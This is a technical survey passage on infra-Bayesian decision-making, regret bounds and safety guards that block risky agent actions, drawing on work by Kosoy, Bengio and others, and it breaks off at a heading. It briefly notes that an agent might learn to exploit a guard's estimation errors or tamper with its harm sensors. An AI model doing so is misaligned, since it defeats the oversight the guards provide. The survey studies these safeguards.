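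The value $U$ averages over chance, the minimum accounts for Knightian uncertainty, and the outer average accounts for ordinary ignorance about which hypothesis is true. The criterion reduces to Bayesian planning when every set has one member, and to robust planning when there is only one set.

In the A/B example, the 0.1 can be either the weight of the hypothesis "B leads to ruin" or the chance of ruin under a single hypothesis. In both cases the agent takes B, as a Bayes-optimal agent does. If "B is safe" and "B leads to ruin" are instead two members of one credal set, the agent takes A, as a robust planner does. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether the modeller assigns a probability at all, not on whether that probability represents ignorance or chance.

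Learning from evidence is harder than in the Bayesian case. Kosoy told Filan, a podcast host, that the obvious method of applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the drone gets a parcel for the town or for the coast, and the drone's credal set contains two models and their mixtures. A town parcel is always on time under the first model and never under the second. A coast parcel can go along the cliffs or inland. Along the cliffs, it is on time with probability 0.2 under the first model and 0.8 under the second. Inland, the probability is 0.5 under both.

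Before the toss, the drone should plan to take the cliffs, which gives an overall chance of success of 0.6 under the first model and 0.4 under the second. The inland plan gives 0.75 and 0.25. After getting a coast parcel, though, a drone that considers only the remaining delivery switches to the inland route, because the worst case is now 0.2 along the cliffs and 0.5 inland. Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents this switch by attaching two numbers to each distribution. The first is its probability for what has happened, here 0.5. The second is its value for what might have happened instead, here 0.5 under the first model and 0 under the second. With these included, the cliffs again have the better worst case, 0.4 against 0.25.

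### When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel developed this framework because regret bounds normally assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. An agent with limited computing power can't rely on this assumption. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent can't even have a perfect model of itself, because it could look at the model's prediction and do the opposite.

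*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty in games. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Alice adopts such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her becomes false, and the same is true with the roles reversed.

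When realizability fails, low regret on the hypotheses in the class doesn't guarantee low regret in the true environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of an agent that sees a 0 or a 1 at each step and chooses between action A, with loss 0, and action B, with loss 1. Its actions don't affect the bits, and all its hypotheses are bandits, in which the chance of a 1 depends only on the current action. The agent takes B as long as the bits alternate, then switches permanently to A after the first exception. Under any bandit hypothesis, an exception comes soon, so the agent takes B fewer than three times on average. But if the real bits alternate forever, the agent takes B at every step.

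Adding a hypothesis for alternating bits solves the problem only for that pattern. The agent may have the same weakness for a sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square greater than 1) and a 0 elsewhere. No finite-state model produces this sequence.

Imprecise hypotheses help because they can describe part of a pattern. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, a hypothesis fixes every second bit at 0 and leaves the other bits open, even if they are too complex for any computer to predict. A Bayesian hypothesis would also have to assign probabilities to those other bits.

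For the square-free sequence, a useful hypothesis is that every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0, while the others can be anything. Suppose the agent loses 3 for each 1, in addition to the cost of its action. An adversary restricted by this hypothesis can put a 1 in two thirds of all positions, so a sensible agent loses 2 per step. If the agent responds to the square-free pattern with the costly action, the adversary can do more damage by producing that pattern. About 61% of the bits are then 1, and the agent loses 2.8 per step, which is a regret of 0.8 per step under the hypothesis. A guarantee of low regret rules out this weakness, even though no hypothesis describes the whole sequence.

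### Regret against the best guaranteed value

In these examples, regret is the gap between what the agent gets and the best worst-case value under the true credal set. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define it for an agent that chooses an action $a$ in each of $T$ rounds. A hypothesis gives each action a credal set $h(a)$ of distributions over what the agent observes, and the action's guaranteed reward is

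$$v_h(a)=\min_{P\in h(a)}\mathbb{E}_P[r].$$

The regret of a policy is then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,h,T)=\max_{\theta}\Big(T\max_a v_h(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all environments consistent with $h$. Such an environment may pick a different distribution from the set in each round and may react to anything the agent did earlier.

Moving a hazard into the credal set lowers the benchmark. Suppose the drone's river route is on time with probability 0.9 on clear days and 0.3 on foggy ones, the road is on time with probability 0.5, and the drone must choose before it can see the weather. A drone that always takes the road has a different regret depending on how the modeller describes the fog:

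| Hypothesis about fog | Benchmark per day | Regret per day of always taking the road |
|---|---|---|
| Every day is clear | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Each day has a 0.5 chance of fog | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Any day may be foggy, with no stated probability | 0.5 | 0 |

With the credal set, the competitor also takes the road, so the drone has no regret for not using the river, even if fog never comes.

The benchmark rises again if the class also includes a narrower hypothesis that is true. When fog never comes, both "every day is clear" and "any day may be foggy" are true. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis must nearly match the best performance guaranteed by any true hypothesis. The drone therefore has to try the river. The imprecise hypothesis justifies avoiding it only when the class contains no hypothesis that describes the fog more precisely.

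Kosoy calls this a weaker notion of regret than the usual one for adversarial bandits, which compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight. If half of all days were foggy, the river would average 0.6, and the road-only drone would have a regret of 0.1 per day by that standard. But an agent can't always achieve low regret by the stronger standard. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust MDPs in which such regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode, whatever the algorithm.

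### Which imprecise hypotheses an agent can learn

Kosoy's 2024 result covers bandits in which linear equations define the credal sets. One example is a computer that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights. The agent can learn the average total, but its uncertainty about the split stays Knightian. Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply, because drivers' behavior is unpredictable and may change abruptly when a light stays red slightly longer. Kosoy still proves that regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of days.

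Appel and Kosoy's 2025 theorem covers much more general classes of hypotheses. It relies on the decision-estimation coefficient, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$. At any time the agent has an estimate of what each action leads to, and some hypotheses in the class $\mathcal{H}$ fit that estimate so well that the results of the agent's next actions will hardly distinguish the two. The coefficient is roughly the lowest regret per round that the agent can guarantee against such hypotheses, given the least helpful estimate. The number $\varepsilon$ sets how close the fit must be.

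An estimate fits an imprecise hypothesis if it lies in or near the credal set. This creates a problem that Bayesian learners don't have. If the hypothesis says that an action earns at least 0.7 and it really earns 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 fits perfectly but is too optimistic. The theorem therefore needs two bounds on the agent's estimates over $T$ rounds, each holding with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first, $\beta$, limits their total squared distance from the true hypothesis. The second, $\alpha$, limits the total amount by which they overstate the reward. The regret is then at most

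$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad\text{with }\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

The theorem assumes that the agent knows how observations determine its reward, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the environment stays consistent with at least one hypothesis in the class. The sets $h(a)$ are also the same in every round, so no mistake can permanently worsen the agent's options.

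For a finite class, Appel and Kosoy obtain suitable estimates from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimates don't fit it. A further, pessimistic bettor profits when the estimates are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. Nobody can then keep winning, which limits both kinds of error. The resulting bounds are

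$$\beta\le\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\qquad \alpha\le\sqrt{T}\left(2\sqrt{\ln 2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right).$$

If there are 1,000 hypotheses, the coefficient equals $\varepsilon$ and $\delta=1/T$, the theorem limits the average regret per round to 0.14 over 10,000 rounds and 0.016 over a million.

The coefficient also indicates which classes an agent can learn. If it shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and good estimates are available, regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. If it shrinks more slowly than every such power, no algorithm achieves this. For robust MDPs that restart after every episode, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $T$ the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. However, their algorithm isn't computationally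 efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for the special case where the arms and outcomes each form a ball and linear equations tie the average outcome to the arm. The agent keeps an ellipsoid summarizing the average outcomes it has seen. It picks the arm that looks best under an optimistic reading of this summary and plays it until the results stray too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. The ellipsoid can be enlarged only about $\log T$ times, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of order $T^{2/3}$, which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved using their notes.

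Small changes make the problem NP-hard. For example, if the ball of outcomes is replaced with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes), finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind, which handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. In the first tests, on four two-armed bandits, the agent was given only ordinary hypotheses and made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

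In their second test, the chance of a reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a chance of at least 0.4. Its regret against the better arm is at most 0.3 per step, while always choosing the first arm can give a regret of 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

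Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, open box behind. The closed box could hold 10 dollars, and the open one held 1 dollar. The agent correctly took only the closed box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. The agent was given the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so this tested decision-making, not learning.

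The test closest to a safety problem had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In risky worlds, the arm that rewarded more often could also cause a loss of 1,000. The regret figures are for a 1% chance of that loss per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm rewarded more often but put "safe" and "risky" into a credal set. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky, and either maximized expected reward (greedy) or used Thompson sampling.

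| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior probability of risk | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
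| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but only as well as a greedy one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the greedy Bayesian agent's. Choosing the worse arm 99 times produces that much regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's caution added to its regret throughout the run. The agent is limited to small sets of hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

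### Unexplained luck, traps and hypotheses of doom

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak". The later regret bounds don't fully answer this criticism, since they too apply only when the environment stays consistent with some hypothesis in the class. In the post's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects the worst from everything else. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. If no hypothesis explains so much good luck, the regret bound no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid the stove.

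One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses of the form "everything unrelated to the stove causes me an average loss of at most $c$". But the average needs a time frame. If the time frame is fixed, ever longer runs of good and bad luck can contradict the hypothesis. If it depends on the agent's own horizon, the hypothesis class may stop being learnable. For example, an agent that expects to live for $n$ days can't test the claim that a stove burns people $n/2$ times and then turns things to gold without first being burned $n/2$ times.

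A commenter on the post replies that the agent would be exploring, like early chemists who mixed substances for reasons that looked foolish to others. A natural algorithm would touch the stove only if doing so might help under some plausible hypothesis. The post's author objects that this agent has already burned its hand many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee. The commenter concedes that the regret bound alone doesn't forbid touching the stove, then proposes a stricter requirement and finds a flaw in it. The commenter tentatively concludes that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to keep testing the stove occasionally.

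Traps also remain a problem. An ordinary environment is a credal set with one member, so an infra-Bayesian learner fails on the two-button panel just as a Bayesian one does. Kosoy has proved that a class of imprecise hypotheses with finitely many states is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does, but a drone that can crash permanently doesn't meet that condition.

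Another worry is that an agent reasoning about worst cases will think only about catastrophes it can't rule out. Infra-Bayesianism partly addresses this. If everything is lost under a hypothesis whatever the agent does, that hypothesis adds the same amount to every policy's score and so doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

This works only if the catastrophe is a separate hypothesis. Suppose a drone earns 0.9 a day by flying, or nothing if there is a solar storm, and always earns 0.1 by staying in the hangar. If "there is a storm every day" is a separate hypothesis with a weight of 5%, flying scores 0.855 and the drone flies. If the modeller puts storms and clear days into one credal set, flying scores 0 and the drone never flies. If a hypothesis's only constraint on storms is that their chance is at most 1% a day, flying has a guaranteed score of 0.891, and the drone can learn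 from experience whether that limit holds.

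## Bounds on harm when the true model is unknown

A safety guarantee for a drone may assume that the chance of a storm is at most 1% per day, and it is reliable only if that assumption is correct. Many safety theorems therefore have two parts: the model is correct with confidence at least $1-\delta$, and if it is correct, the probability of harm is at most $\varepsilon$. The number $\delta$ covers epistemic uncertainty and $\varepsilon$ covers aleatoric uncertainty.

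If the model is wrong, harm could be certain, so the overall probability of harm is at most

$$\delta+(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon.$$

Swapping the values of $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ leaves the total $\delta+\varepsilon$ unchanged but changes the risk over repeated flights. Suppose a drone with a doubtful model has $\delta=1\%$ and a per-flight $\varepsilon$ of $0.1\%$, while a drone on a gusty route has $\delta=0.1\%$ and a per-flight $\varepsilon$ of $1\%$. The bound for a single flight is 1.1% in both cases, but over 100 flights it rises to 10% for the drone with the doubtful model and 63% for the one on the gusty route. More testing can reduce $\delta$, but to reduce $\varepsilon$ the operator has to change the drone or the route.

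In most such theorems, $\delta$ is the probability that unrepresentative data lead the agent to exclude the true model. It describes how reliable the method is before the data arrive, not the agent's confidence in its model afterwards.

### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous may give the wrong answer, because most of the theories may be wrong. The highest estimate of the danger from any theory in the set can't be lower than the true risk, because the set includes the correct theory. Some theories fit the evidence much better than others, though, so only those that are still plausible should count toward the maximum.

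To decide which hypotheses are plausible, the agent ranks them by posterior weight and goes down the list. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a share $\alpha$ of the total weight up to and including that hypothesis. Let $I_t$ be the set it keeps at step $t$, and let $h^*$ be the true hypothesis, with prior weight $\zeta(h^*)$. If $\alpha<\delta\,\zeta(h^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

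$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid h^*,a)\ \le\ \max_{h\in I_t}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid h,a)$$

for every action $a$ at every step, given what the agent has seen so far.

The proof tracks the posterior weight of the true hypothesis. Unlucky data can lower this weight, but the expected value of its reciprocal never increases when the data come from the true hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, a standard result, the probability that the weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. For example, if the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, its weight stays above 0.05% forever with probability at least 95%. The proof holds even if the data depend on the agent's earlier choices.

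If the observations are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the agent eventually needs to check only the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data this takes.

Both results assume that the true hypothesis is on a countable list and has positive prior weight. The designer also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing which hypothesis is true. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ must be below 5 in 100 million. The set of plausible hypotheses may then be so large that almost any action would be unacceptable under at least one of them.

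Bengio and colleagues use the bound to build a guard, a program that rejects an action if its probability of harm exceeds a threshold under any plausible hypothesis. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of such runtime checks, describes a similar rule for a robot whose state is uncertain. The robot may take only actions that are safe in every state it could be in. This set of states grows when its sensor data are out of date.

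The confidence $1-\delta$ covers all steps at once, but the threshold applies to each action separately. As Bengio and colleagues point out, 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing harm have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) finds the same weakness in a common kind of shield, which blocks an action if it raises the risk of reaching a bad state by too large a factor. Because these shields check each action on its own, they don't guarantee any overall level of safety.

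### The guard's verdict depends on the partition

In the A/B example, action B has a 10% overall chance of ruin however the modeller writes the belief. Suppose the guard's threshold is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so that every hypothesis in the table counts as plausible:

| Hypotheses about B and their weights | Average harm | Worst plausible harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B is safe" (0.9) and "B leads to ruin" (0.1) | 0.1 | 1 | Blocked |
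| B has a 0.1 chance of ruin (1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | Allowed |
| B has a 0.2 chance of ruin (0.5) and B has no chance of ruin (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.2 | Blocked |

A guard that compared the average harm with the threshold would allow B in all three rows. The bound holds in every row because it concerns harm under the true hypothesis. If B's true chance of ruin is 0.1, the guard correctly places it below 0.15.

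Although finer hypotheses can make the guard stricter, they can also make it more lenient. Suppose the modeller replaces "B leads to ruin" with ten hypotheses of weight 0.01 each, which differ only in what causes the ruin. None of them reaches the 5% share, so the guard ignores them all and allows B. To restore the guarantee at $\delta=5\%$, the designer would have to lower $\alpha$ below 0.0005.

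### Testing the guard on exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guard on a bandit with ten arms. A hidden list of ten binary digits determines each arm's average reward, and the agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. Each arm's rewards vary randomly around its average, and the bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a limit. The limit is close to the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

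With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guard rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guard rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guard performed similarly to one that used the average harm probability, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. Even when the guard used the true hypothesis, many agents died at a threshold of 0.1, because the risk accumulated over the episode.

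The theorem guarantees that the guard's estimate of an action's harm probability is at least as high as the true value with probability at least $1-1024\,\alpha$. This bound is only informative when $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. In the tests, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 0.5, a guard with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated it.

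More data won't always settle which hypothesis is true. For example, as long as the sensors work, the agent can't tell whether its harm signal measures harm itself or only what the sensors record as harm. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guard probably keeps both hypotheses. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the true hypothesis, the guard can then block the first attempt to tamper.

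Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to limit needless rejections of proposed actions and how to find the most cautious plausible hypothesis quickly. Another is that a learned estimator will make errors, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this last problem. Its predictor learns to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements about the world. A guard uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system acts and if it abstains, and blocks the action if acting raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. Raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, for instance, adds 0.70 to the log-odds. These probabilities are averages over hypotheses, so the guard's decision on B is the same under every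 partition.

Bengio and colleagues' theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by $C\times R$. Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with the same training loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. They argue that $R$ is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors, and that $C$ stays small if training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The guarantee is relative to the posterior rather than the truth, so it doesn't cover hazards that can't be inferred from the data or mistakes caused by too little data.

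### Safety as being able to return

A guard can reject actions, but an agent that is still learning also needs a way to explore. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safe exploration as keeping the ability to return home. Suppose the operator recalls a robot at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. An exploration policy is safe at level $p$ if some return policy satisfies

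$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\zeta}\big[\Pr_h(\text{the robot gets home from }S_T)\big]\ge p.$$

A single return policy must work under every hypothesis. If the robot knows that either the upper or the lower path leads back but can't tell which, that knowledge doesn't make the trip safe.

The level $p$ is a single number that averages over both ignorance and chance. In one of their grid worlds, a robot can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. A move has a safety level of 0.8 because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. A move with a known 20% chance of breaking a wheel would have the same level. The robot could learn the height by first looking from another square, but looking would not reduce the chance of breaking a wheel.

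Deciding whether any policy reaches a given level is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that is easy to check. They plan in the MDP with averaged transition probabilities and subtract a penalty for ignorance at each step. For example, a slope may be either always passable or never passable, with a probability of 0.8 that it is passable. The averaged model gives the robot a fresh 80% chance at every attempt, so without the penalty, a robot that keeps trying would seem certain to get home. With the penalty, its estimated chance of getting home is 0.6, which is conservative because the true chance is 0.8.

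Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometers of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Without a safety condition, it soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing the entropy of its height map by 3,214. With safety levels of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, the reductions were 7,680, 12,660 and 35,975, so the rover learned more at all three levels than it did without a safety condition. When they required a level of 0.98 but left out the penalty for ignorance, the rover did as badly as with no safety condition.

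An explorer may need to check that each move is safe as well as that it can return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested explorers on Martian terrain, with limits on which moves were safe. An explorer that obeyed the limits but ignored the way back soon had no safe path to its next target. One that considered only the way back ignored the danger of the terrain, since every state was reachable in its model. The paper's algorithm checks both conditions, and it explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

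### Optimism about reward and pessimism about harm

Later algorithms let the designer attach a cost to each harmful event and set a budget $d$ for the expected total. A common approach is to learn a model that predicts the next state, $\mu_n(s,a)$, along with its epistemic uncertainty, $u_n(s,a)$. The plausible models after $n$ episodes are those whose predictions $f$ satisfy

$$|f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,u_n(s,a)$$

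in every state $s$ and for every action $a$, where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the margin. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics stay within these margins in all episodes. The agent explores optimistically, seeking out what it knows least about, but judges safety by the worst plausible model.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) introduced the algorithm ActSafe, which does this in two stages. It first chooses policies that visit uncertain states, as long as the policies' worst plausible cost is within the budget. This shrinks the margins and lets the agent recognize more policies as safe. The algorithm then looks for the safe policy with the highest reward. The paper proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that after finitely many episodes the agent finds a nearly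 optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, normally distributed noise of known variance and at least one policy that is safe from the start.

In tests with a simulated pendulum, ActSafe did not violate the safety constraints while learning. A version that planned with the average model, ignoring $u_n$, was unsafe. For tasks where the agent sees only images, As and colleagues first let it collect 200,000 steps of data without penalizing unsafe behavior. ActSafe then violated the constraints much less than other methods, but still did so sometimes.

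SOOPER, by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, adds a fallback policy that the designer has trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The fallback may perform poorly, but it must be safe under every model that was plausible at the start. Before each action $a_t$, SOOPER checks whether

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where $c_\tau$ is the cost at step $\tau$ and $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ and then following the fallback. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the proposed action and the fallback would together cost at most 5, the agent goes ahead. If they might cost 7, it switches to the fallback.

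SOOPER uses the average model and adds a penalty $\lambda\,\|u_n(s,a)\|$ to the cost of each step, because searching for the worst plausible model at every step would be too slow. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\lambda$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their proof requires the safe fallback and assumptions much like ActSafe's.

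This is a two-part guarantee, but its second part limits an expected cost instead of a probability. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of a crash, and the budget $d$ plays the role of $\varepsilon$. Discounting weakens the limit. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash after 100 steps has a discounted cost of only 0.37, so a budget of 0.01 permits a 2.7% chance of a crash at that point.

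SOOPER improves its policy by simulating episodes in its own model. A simulated episode ends whenever the agent would have to switch to the fallback, and the agent then receives the reward the fallback is guaranteed to earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch where it can safely earn more. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER pursues the task from the start, with a bonus for visiting uncertain states. After $N$ episodes, its total regret is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The bound on average regret goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough with $N$.

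Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the fallback had trained on. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget on every task, and it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the budget on the same task. They then used SOOPER to train a real remote-controlled race car to steer around three tires to reach a goal. Over five runs, SOOPER's reward rose to about twice the fallback's, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. In simulation, SOOPER also remained safe when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed its actions, which ranged from -1 to 1.

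The experiments are less strict than the theorem because they estimate SOOPER's epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, with no guarantee that the true dynamics lie within the resulting margins. If all the networks make the same mistake, the estimated uncertainty is zero. The method also relies on resets between episodes, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without them as an open problem.

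### When the model records ignorance as noise

All these bounds depend on the model's account of its own ignorance. SOOPER's proof shows how much can go wrong if the model mistakes some of that ignorance for noise. The penalty weight that guarantees safety is

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is a constant, $m$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The weight falls as the noise rises, because a small error in the predicted state matters less when noise would have blurred the result anyway.

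If the model records epistemic uncertainty as noise, the penalty shrinks for two reasons. Suppose $u_n$ and $\sigma$ are equal, and the model wrongly records three quarters of the epistemic variance as noise. Its reported $u_n$ falls by half and its estimate of $\sigma$ rises, so the penalty falls by 62% if the other terms stay the same. The agent then uses the fallback too late, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

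Ordinary calibration tests may not reveal the mistake. Suppose action B always leads to ruin at 100 of 1,000 sites and never does at the others, but the model gives ruin a 10% chance at every site. The forecast matches the overall frequency. A guard with a threshold of 0.15 allows B everywhere, including the 100 sites where ruin is certain. The theorems require the true model of each site to be among the plausible ones, and that condition fails at every site here. Repeated trials at one site would expose the error, but the agent can't try again after ruin.

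Treating noise as ignorance is also dangerous. Suppose B has an independent 10% chance of causing ruin each time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, "B is always safe" and "B always leads to ruin". The guard blocks B at first. If someone overrides the guard once and B does no harm, the agent rules out the second hypothesis and the guard allows B from then on, although each attempt still has a 10% chance of causing ruin.

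An agent may never settle on one hypothesis if the true one isn't among those it considers. Bengio and colleagues show this for a fair coin and an agent that considers only two hypotheses, in which the coin is equally biased in opposite directions. The evidence keeps shifting between the two, and the agent comes arbitrarily close to certainty about each infinitely often. If only one of them predicts harm from some action, a guard will sometimes treat that hypothesis as implausible and allow the action, however much data the agent has.

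*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that better calibration cannot reveal a hazard that no hypothesis includes. It recommends checking a model's critical assumptions while the system runs. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guards that predict the results of actions proposed by agents built on large language models. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Strict use sometimes helped, but it required much more computation and could prevent agents from finishing their tasks.

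An agent can ask for help when it recognizes its own ignorance, but it has no reason to ask if it mistakes that ignorance for noise. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), for example, the agent returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes acting alone too risky.

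## Safe baselines and mentors

When a mistake is permanent and the only way to test an action is to take it, an agent alone can't guarantee that it will do well. In the two-button panel, for example, every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 under one of the two arrangements. The agent needs outside information. A person who has seen the wiring, for instance, can tell the agent which button works, so it doesn't have to risk pressing the wrong one to find out.

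The difference between ignorance and chance also matters in practice when the agent can get outside help. If a coin inside the panel has already landed, someone who saw it can tell the agent which button to press, but nobody can do so if the coin lands only when the agent presses a button.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

The simplest outside information is that one action is always safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* considers an agent that can abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The policy earns at most 1 per round, but its losses have no limit. The paper measures how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a typical one, and assumes the policy's reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

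The agent has to be careful from the start. If very unfamiliar situations are so common that the average distance is infinite, an algorithm that always follows the policy in the first round has infinite expected regret for some reward function. But even a cautious algorithm can't guarantee sublinear regret when every situation is too unfamiliar. Suppose $L=1$ and each of 1,000 rounds presents a situation at distance 1,000. The policy might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the agent can't learn which by abstaining. If it tries the policy once and the policy is bad, its regret is 999. If it never tries the policy and the policy is good, its regret is 1,000. The paper's algorithm follows the policy only in a trusted region around typical situations, and stops following it wherever the evidence already shows that it does harm.

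Other theorists assume a baseline whose risk is below the safety limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a crash per flight and the baseline's risk is 0.4%. The drone can then try an unknown policy on a random 0.6% of flights and stay within the limit, even if that policy always crashes. Fallback policies such as SOOPER's also rely on a safe baseline, but one doesn't always exist. For example, doing nothing is safe for a parked drone but not for one in mid-air.

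### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

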